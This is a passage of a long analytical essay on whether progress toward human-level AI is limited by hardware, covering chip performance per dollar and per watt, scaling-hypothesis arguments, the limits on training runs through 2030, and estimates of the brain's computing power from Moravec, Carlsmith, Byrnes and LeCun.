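At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute would use up Fu's 23-fold headroom in about two years. If each step in ability takes ten times as much compute, that headroom allows one step and part of another. This is enough to refute the claim that a lack of hardware must stop progress in 2026 or 2027. But if human-level AI needs thousands of times more compute, the headroom only postpones the hardware shortage.

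The possible gain looks larger for inference, where going from 5% utilisation to 100% would be a twentyfold increase. But much of that capacity is idle because moving data is slow, which is Dettmers's point. To produce one token for one user, a GPU has to read every parameter it needs from memory, and it then does only about one operation per byte. An H100 reads roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes per second and can do about 10¹⁵ operations in that time, so it would need some 300 operations per byte to stay busy. Companies get more operations per byte by serving many users each time the GPU reads the parameters. Better kernels also help, but they cannot make the memory faster.

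Meta's figure raises a similar doubt about training. The same run reached about 39% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak on the specification sheet. Part of the "unused" capacity may therefore be speed that training can't use.

Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode's outline, they converged on the view that AI's impact comes from how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. That brings them closer on widespread use, but it leaves open whether a first human-level system needs better chips.

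### What the chips sold since 2018 show

Dettmers claims that performance per dollar peaked around 2018, but he gives no prices. Epoch AI's data allow a fairly strict test, because Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving its precision therefore does not count as an improvement. By this measure, Nvidia's GB200, which began selling in volume in late 2024, does about 2.7 times as much per dollar as its A100 from 2020. That is a gain of roughly 25% per year, all of it after the supposed peak. The A100 already had tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, so the introduction of those features cannot explain the gain.

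On this evidence, hardware did not peak in 2018, at least not in specifications and prices. Real workloads may gain less, since Epoch AI uses peak speeds and memory can keep a chip from reaching them. Improvement has also been uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Google's TPU v6e does two and a half times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that lead comes from pricing, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

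Dettmers is right that special features account for much of the longer trend. Epoch AI's hardware database shows that raw operations per second grew by about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and lower precision added to that growth. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives a higher rate of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, and attributes it to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. By either figure, chips have kept improving for reasons besides lower precision.

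Energy efficiency gives Dettmers more support. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from SemiAnalysis, compares generations of Nvidia chips at a fixed precision of 8 bits. Computation per watt rose 47% from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. Generations are about two years apart, so the yearly gains were 21% and 35%, both below the 40% that Epoch AI measured up to 2024. The figures are second-hand and cover one company, but they suggest that the energy efficiency of basic calculation is still improving, though more slowly than the long-run trend.

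Nvidia advertises much larger gains for whole systems. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims up to 50 times as much inference per megawatt for Blackwell as for Hopper on one model, DeepSeek-R1, and up to ten times as much for Rubin as for Blackwell. These are a seller's best cases. If they are even roughly right, most of the improvement comes from software, number formats, memory and links between chips, because the chips' calculation per watt less than doubled each time. Dettmers named the same sources but forecast that they will soon run out. Nvidia's promise of a further tenfold gain from Rubin in 2026 counts against the earlier of his two dates, and it is too soon to check the later one, 2027.

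### How far chips are from physical limits

Engineers have predicted the end of chip progress before. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote that smaller ones would overheat, leak and fail. Manufacturers solved those problems, often with techniques that had existed in research laboratories for years. A second wave of warnings came in 1996. Moravec expected quantum devices to join ordinary transistors within about a decade. They did not, but transistors kept shrinking.

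Landauer's principle sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. At its best, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, roughly 250 million times as much. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one FLOP involves many bits, and a real chip must also charge its wires and switch its transistors reliably. How close ordinary transistors can get to that minimum depends on engineering. If they stop improving far above it, further gains would have to come from devices that work differently.

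### Models too large for separate memory

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their proposal for such a device on the size of the brain. They note that the largest AI models have about 10¹² parameters, while a human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Real neurons also behave in far more complicated ways than the units of an artificial network. They therefore suggest that human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or even 10²¹. Their definition sets no limit on cost, though they want to make such models cheap to run.

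Wright and colleagues consider a model with 10¹⁸ parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill an exabyte, which takes about 250 square metres of today's densest flash memory. Reading them once through a link that carries 10¹² bits per second would take 90 days. They conclude that such models are impractical on any computer that keeps its memory apart from its processor, as present computers do.

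Their alternative is to build the model into the material of the device. In one design, light pulses carry the input into a block of glass whose fine structure encodes the parameters. As the light spreads through the glass, it carries out the network's calculation, and detectors on the far side read the answer. The device doesn't have to fetch parameters from memory, because the light passes through them. So far this is a concept supported by rough calculations. The nearest working product is a digital chip from the start-up Taalas, with a small language model of 8 billion parameters wired into it. Taalas reports that the chip runs the model about ten times as fast as a GPU on a tenth of the power.

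The case for needing so many parameters is weak, and Wright and colleagues themselves "don't claim to know the answer". Synapses and parameters are different things, and nobody knows how many parameters it takes to do the work of a given number of synapses. As Byrnes's calculator example also suggests, a program that does the brain's job may not need a counterpart for every part of the brain. Wright and colleagues also argue that people have always found uses for larger computers. That gives engineers a reason to build the device, but it doesn't show that human-level AI requires it.

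Even if the lower figure is right, running one copy would not require a new kind of device. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 12,500 of them, costing about $375 million, could hold 10¹⁵ one-byte parameters. Each chip would read only its own share of the parameters, which takes about 27 milliseconds. The GPUs that xAI owns could hold forty copies. At 10¹⁸ parameters, a single copy would need 12.5 million H100s, which is more than half the number of chips the industry had shipped by late 2025. Somewhere between those two sizes, hardware becomes an obstacle to building even the first system, rather than only to its widespread use.

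Training lowers that boundary. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text. A model with 10¹⁵ parameters trained on ten trillion tokens, roughly the amount used for LLMs in 2024, would take 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about $60 billion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. But developers usually train larger models on more text, at about twenty tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training would cost about $120 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output.

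The glass block would not reduce that bill, because it only runs models that are already trained. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would adopt such devices if training models for them proved infeasible. The devices would also help little in the search for a new algorithm, because testing a change to a hardwired model means manufacturing another device, whereas a researcher who changes a line of code can test it on a GPU the same afternoon.

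## The view that more of the existing hardware is enough

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, an LLM with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. The design was simple and two years old, yet GPT-3 could pick up new tasks, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its input. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, treats this as evidence for an old idea, that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms applied to varied data on a very large scale. Branwen argues that once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, they can "simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks), and more sophisticated behaviour will follow.

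Branwen calls this the strong scaling hypothesis. In 2020 he attributed a weak version to DeepMind. He thought its researchers expected to find a separate algorithm for each function of the brain, using compute to search for them. LeCun's position resembles the weak version. Only the strong version implies that human-level AI needs neither a new chip nor a new theory.

Branwen also thought that developers already had enough hardware for a much larger model. GPT-3 had cost roughly $5 million to train, and he estimated that a version a hundred times larger would cost about 1% of what the Manhattan Project did. He called the unused capacity a "hardware overhang" and concluded that a lack of conviction held developers back more than a lack of chips. His hypothesis allows for a human-level system to be expensive at first, since he considers it "easier to make something efficient after it exists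 than before".

People in AI companies have made similar claims. Branwen quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the ideas behind large neural networks "were all there" and that the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction to combine them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI is here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. *AI in 2030*, a recent publication by the research institute Epoch AI, is more cautious. It calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" but also counts new algorithms and data among the crucial factors.

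### How quantity makes up for quality

A developer can replace one fast chip with several slower ones because most of the work of training splits into independent parts. At each step, each chip takes a share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change to predict that share better. The chips then combine their results and start the next step. Two chips that are each half as fast can process the same share in the same time, though they take up more space, usually use more electricity and spend more time exchanging results.

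According to the scaling hypothesis, a larger training run can also replace a cleverer algorithm. Branwen argues that neural networks are "lazy" and first learn whatever most easily reduces their errors. A network that sees a few thousand sums can memorise the answers, but the internet contains too many sums to memorise. With enough parameters and examples, the network eventually predicts better by learning to add, without an engineer having to program the rule.

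Branwen applies the same reasoning to everything else people write about. A model that predicts that ice cream will melt in a freezer will do badly on some sentences, and it can only correct such errors by learning how freezers work. He estimates people's error in predicting text at about 0.7 bits per character, where lower is better. He argues that a model that matched people on every text would have to understand whatever people understand when they predict.

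The argument shows why perfect prediction would require understanding, but it does not show that developers can afford to get close enough. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, Branwen uses this formula for the prediction error, or loss:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training compute, measured in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and a thousand times as much by 28%. Halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much. Branwen thinks the last small reductions matter most, because they depend on the hardest reasoning, but he admits he cannot say which abilities a given reduction would bring. He also lists ways the approach could have failed. For example, it might have needed more text than exists, or abstract thought might have required an entirely different architecture.

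### How much the build-out has used better chips

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 machines and measured the trend among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of these top-ten machines grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so by this count better chips accounted for half the growth.

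Part of the improvement in each chip came from spending more money and electricity on it, however. The machines' hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold, both faster than the number of chips. Performance per dollar therefore rose only about 1.3-fold a year, and Pilz and colleagues put the gain in performance per watt at 1.34-fold. Measured per dollar or per joule, hardware innovation supplied only about 30% of the growth. The leading machines of 2019 and 2025 show the same pattern:

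| | Summit (2019) | Colossus (2025) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7-fold |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23-fold |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35-fold |
| Computing performance | | | over 50-fold |

Performance per watt a little more than doubled in six years, and performance per dollar rose by about half. Summit belongs to a US government laboratory, and public buyers often get discounts, so the true gain per dollar was probably larger.

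Growth has since sped up, but the split has stayed about the same. Epoch AI measures a data centre's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The record for a single site rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity doubled every ten months over roughly the same period. So more electricity accounts for about 70% of the recent growth, and more computation per watt for the other 30%.

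Even a 30% annual improvement adds up over several years. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate their trends to a machine in 2030 with a hundred times the performance of Colossus. It would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. A hundred copies of Colossus would have 20 million chips, cost $700 billion and draw 30 gigawatts. The scaling hypothesis doesn't require a new kind of device, but forecasts of how far scaling can go usually rely on ordinary chips continuing to improve.

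### What the gains of 2026 show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests on one scale. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and interprets it by converting it into expected scores on particular tests. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, which is close to the pace since 2024. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November, so newer tables may give somewhat different values.

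The gains were more dramatic on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can learn how unfamiliar game-like environments work by trying things out. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation considers scores with this harness the fair way to compare models.

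Someone who believes in scaling would expect both results, but they cannot show how much of the gain came from scale, because developers changed their methods at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on alignment, pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of data) and reinforcement learning (training that strengthens the behaviour that leads to success when a model attempts tasks). Latent Space describes Astra as the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and as "lightly looped", meaning it runs data through some of its layers more than once. OpenAI therefore changed the cluster and the architecture in the same release.

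Astra's second ARC-AGI-3 score shows how much can depend on the software around a model. With a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points above its first score, without further training.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out half a year earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had got more out of reinforcement learning and out of letting the model reason at length before answering. These methods may also have sped up AI progress in general. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, shows the best ECI score growing almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, starting roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps. Training compute grew at a steady rate of about fivefold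 a year, so its growth does not explain the speedup.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) divides the yearly gain into a factor of 4.5 from training compute, 3 from better training algorithms and 3 from improvements made after the initial training. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 40% of the total. The last factor is an informal estimate by Anthropic, so the split is rough.

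Defenders of scaling can answer that reinforcement learning and long reasoning are themselves simple, general methods that improve with compute. On this reading, GPT-5 shows that OpenAI had found a better use for its chips, which were no less important than before. Branwen anticipated this in his essay, asking in 2020 whether developers would soon be discussing models a hundred times the size of GPT-3, with video in their data and with reinforcement learning and planning added. A note added in October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes".

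This reply changes the claim, though. If developers keep adding methods, the record cannot show that the methods of 2020 or 2026 would reach human level through scale alone. It does support a weaker claim, that large clusters of ordinary chips and a steady supply of small improvements are enough. On this view, human-level AI still needs research, but not a new kind of chip or a breakthrough of the sort LeCun expects.

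### High scores and ordinary work

A system can do very well on tests and still be unable to do a person's job. Within days of Astra's launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, rejected the claim that it is AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra's result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

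Epoch AI made a more direct comparison in November 2026, when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. The models included newer versions of the leading systems, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The tasks come from one research organisation, and other jobs may be easier or harder to automate.

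Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), gives one reason why high scores may not carry over to jobs. A model that is right 95% of the time does very well on single questions, but if a task has twenty steps that all have to be right, it would succeed only about 36% of the time. Each further cut in the error rate also requires a more than proportional increase in scale.

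In his essay, Branwen replies to such objections by arguing that experts in 2015 saw the flaws in the systems of their day and imagined that those flaws would never go away. ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of a flaw that mostly did. Its designers chose tasks that were easy for people and nearly impossible for AI, and most of that gap disappeared in six months. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says on OpenAI's launch page that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

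The reply is a good reason not to treat a current failure as permanent. But it would apply to any failure, so it doesn't help estimate how much more compute AI would need to do an employee's work. Epoch AI's test is closer than ARC-AGI-3 to what "human-level" means here, and its results show that the scale and methods of late 2026 were not yet enough.

### How far the build-out can go

Barak, then a computer scientist at Harvard, also worked out what scaling alone might cost. He assumed for the sake of argument that "scale is all you need" for a system that works as an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He guessed very roughly that such a system would need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. Training costs rise with the square of a model's size because larger models also need more text, so he estimated $50 billion for the smaller model and $5 trillion for the larger. He treated affordable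 mass use as a separate stage.

Those were 2022 prices. With the rules of thumb used earlier (six operations per parameter per token, twenty tokens per parameter, 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar), training the first model would take about 10²⁸ FLOP and cost $12 billion, and training the second would take about 10³⁰ FLOP and cost $1.2 trillion. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

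Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. By the same rules of thumb, that is enough for a model with about 40 trillion parameters, in the middle of Barak's range. The analysis considers four possible limits:

| Limit | What could be available by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
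|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is likely to run short first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expects more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two, and a longer run by a factor of three. With this 24-fold reduction, the run would need about 6 gigawatts. If chips had stopped improving in 2024, it would need about 23 gigawatts. No single site is likely to have that much by 2030, so developers would have to spread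 the run over data centres in several regions.

Later work agrees with these figures. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. If the record for power at a single site, now held by Colossus 2, keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 9 gigawatts in the spring of 2029. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this growth becomes harder to sustain because developers, who used to rent small amounts of compute, now have to wait for new data centres and chip factories.

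In 2024, chip manufacturers were short of high-bandwidth memory and of the equipment that packages it with the processor, but they have expanded since. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will approach 600 million by early 2030. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need only a small part of that stock, although developers also need chips to serve their users.

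Capital may become a tighter limit than chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would exceed $600 billion a year after two more years. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Its August study of Anthropic still found financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that spending cannot keep up its pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

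According to the same essay, natural text should run out around then. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words. A model with 40 trillion parameters would need about 800 trillion tokens, so developers would have to add images, video or text written by AI models, or reuse the same text. Reinforcement learning depends less on new text, but *Slowdown After 2028* cites signs that it mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If so, it could not make up for a lack of data indefinitely.

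Delays are a different kind of limit, because buying more chips does not remove them. A model has to finish one training step before starting the next, and within each step data must pass through its layers in order. Developers can make use of extra chips by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size a larger batch adds little. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) finds that such problems begin to limit training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and puts the absolute limit at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Developers might be able to increase batch sizes enough to get around this. Otherwise, they would need chips and connections that respond faster, rather than more of the existing ones.

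Developers who rely on existing hardware can thus increase training compute by perhaps another factor of 400 before limits on money, power and data slow them down. Once spending stops growing, their compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. If performance per dollar rises by 30% to 49% each year, a further 400-fold increase would take 15 to 23 years. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly projects that developers will need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's scaling.

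## How much computation a human-level system needs

Whether another 400-fold increase in training compute is enough depends on how much computation human-level AI needs. The brain is the only example of human-level intelligence, so most estimates start with how much computation it does per second. These estimates give the compute needed to run a human-level system, and some researchers have used them to estimate the compute needed to train one.

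### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image. The retina processes roughly ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 100 million instructions per image, or a billion per second. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

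The weakest step is the last one, where Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count gives a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹² instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but he had no separate evidence for it.

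### Counting signals between neurons

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He set no limit on cost and assumed that the right software was available.

His main method counts signals. Neurons send each other short electrical pulses called spikes, and a spike that arrives at a synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes each one receives and by the arithmetic needed to reproduce a spike's effect:

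10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a human-level system, and gives less than a 10% chance that such a system needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts, but he warns that those who agreed to talk may have favoured low estimates.

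In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses the same formula with lower values. He uses 10¹⁴ synapses because he thinks the higher count treats every neuron as if it had as many connections as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also favours the lower firing rate. He allows one FLOP per spike, though in a model he finds plausible, a neuron mostly combines its inputs with simple logical steps (ANDs and ORs) that would take much less. These values give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit because it leaves out the hundredfold reduction he expects from running the brain's method directly on a chip. The RTX 4090 graphics card does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is within that range.

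Forecasters have given higher numbers. Byrnes cites a question on the prediction site Metaculus, where the median answer from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The question was about a less capable system than the one Byrnes considers, five years after its first demonstration.

A different approach measures how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a machine follows links in a large network. If synapses count as links and spikes as traffic, the brain reaches between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) converts this into 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 500 FLOP for each link followed. That ratio is a property of computers, so the estimate depends on how well supercomputers handle such traffic as well as on the brain.

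AI Impacts counts hardware as human-level only if it costs no more than a person, which it puts at $100 an hour. Over a chip's three-year life, that comes to $2.6 million, enough to buy about 87 H100s at $30,000 each. Those chips do almost 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, well inside the range of estimates. In 2017, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware was already human-level in this sense.

Physics also limits how much the brain can compute. At Landauer's minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, a brain running on 25 watts can erase at most about 8 × 10²¹ bits per second. The brain probably does far less computation than that. As Byrnes points out, a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a spike, without calculating anything. Carlsmith does not consider arguments from physical limits conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that the true requirement exceeds this limit.

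### Where LeCun's number may come from

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun estimated that matching the computing power of one brain would take 100,000 to a million GPUs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU, that is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range.

The number probably comes from a count of synapses. *LLM vs. a cat?*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes an interview from February 2024 in which LeCun multiplied a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000 synapses each. He equated the resulting 1.6 trillion synapses with an LLM's parameters and concluded that the largest LLMs were about the size of a cat's brain. By the same conversion, a human brain corresponds to a model with 10¹⁴ parameters.

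But that alone does not explain why he needs so many GPUs. If each parameter takes one byte, 1,250 H100s can hold the model. Keeping even 100,000 of them busy would take a million operations per second for every synapse, while Carlsmith's highest values allow a hundred. LeCun's ratio may be older than the chips he was talking about. With GPUs like those of 2016, which were about a hundred times slower, it would mean 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 1,000 to 10,000 H100s.

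### The estimates in chips

The table uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For the upper figure from AI Impacts, the conversion is:

3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip = 340 chips

This assumes the chips run at full speed. At 20% utilisation, the same job would take 1,700 chips. Newer chips are a few times faster, but the choice of estimate changes the numbers more.

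| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 to 340 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |
| LeCun, from his GPU count | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
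| Physical ceiling at 25 watts, counting one erased bit as one FLOP | 8 × 10²¹ | 8 million |

Any estimate up to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s counts against the view that better hardware must come first, at least for running a system. The few hundred chips needed to reach that speed cost around $10 million, which many companies and universities could afford. These estimates fit both of the other positions, because they don't show whether the software will come from a new idea or from training larger models. If the requirement is as low as Byrnes estimates, even widespread use would not need better chips.

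LeCun's range fits his distinction between building human-level AI and using it widely, since it allows a few copies but not mass use. If the requirement is even a little above 10²¹ FLOP/s, the first system would need better hardware too, since the largest single site in May 2026 had the computing power of 760,000 H100s. The physical ceiling is above that point, but it is only about half of what all the AI chips in the world could do in January 2026.

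### Why the numbers are so far apart

A spike arriving at a synapse is a chemical event, and researchers have to decide how many arithmetic operations to count it as. That choice alone accounts for a factor of 100 in Carlsmith's range, which spans a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith found that some experts accept a simple model of the neuron until evidence shows that it leaves out something important, while others start with the cell's full chemistry and want evidence before they simplify it.

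Neuroscientists cannot yet tell who is right. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but no simulation behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and change every part of it, they could not work out how it processes information.

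Researchers also disagree about how much of the brain's computation a human-level system needs. Byrnes quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who noted that a program can play chess better than any person with much less than an insect's brain. Byrnes guesses that such a program has under 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. If science resembles chess in this respect, the brain is a poor guide to how much computation AI needs. Christiano thought science makes better use of a brain than chess does, but could not say how much better.

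Byrnes expects that leaving out functions such as smell would reduce the computation needed by only about a factor of two. He sees more room for reduction in the differences between what brains and chips do well. The cerebellum, for example, contains half of the brain's neurons, and he thinks it exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals, a problem a computer would not have.

Memory is a separate requirement, and estimates of it differ even more. Moravec gives each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. Storing this would take 1,250 H100s, although a tenth of one H100 could do the computation he estimates. Byrnes first put the brain's stored information at no more than 10 gigabytes, ten thousand times less. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge an LLM has, which he put at about 10¹⁰ bits after compression, and multiplied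 that by ten. By his estimate, the brain has a thousand synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes suggests that this is because synapses also calculate, so the brain may need a thousand of them to use one piece of information in a thousand calculations.

Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 doesn't have that much memory, but Byrnes still stands by his conclusion about the gaming PC.

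A chip must also read its memory fast enough. The RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so it could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks that is plenty, because people do not search their whole memory with every thought. For example, a painting may remind someone of a drawing from school only after they get a hint.

A program that copies the brain synapse by synapse needs far more memory. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he regenerated the anatomy at every time step. Storing the connection strengths would take 125,000 H100s, which is within LeCun's range. Memory requirements can therefore justify a number like his only for a system that imitates the brain in detail, which LeCun does not propose to build.

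### From running to training

AI models need far more computation for training than for a single use. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train. For humans, Byrnes estimates that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had estimated the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

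The simplest training estimate assumes that a system needs as much computation to reach human level as a brain performs between birth and adulthood. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years (about 6 × 10⁸ seconds). At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that costs about $600,000. xAI used roughly 800 times as much computation to train Grok 4.

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right for the brain, developers already have more than enough hardware to match the computation a brain does during a human upbringing, but they lack a method that learns as well from each operation. This supports LeCun and Byrnes's claim that an algorithm is missing. With LeCun's own GPU count, twenty years of the brain's computation comes to between 6 × 10²⁸ and 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI considers likely to be feasible by 2030, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is within that range. However, the brain may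 have a head start because evolution shaped it before birth.

### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much compute training it would take, forecast how fast developers' effective compute would grow, and calculated when they would have enough. Her forecast depends partly on the price of a training run, but she does not require the finished system to work as cheaply as a person.

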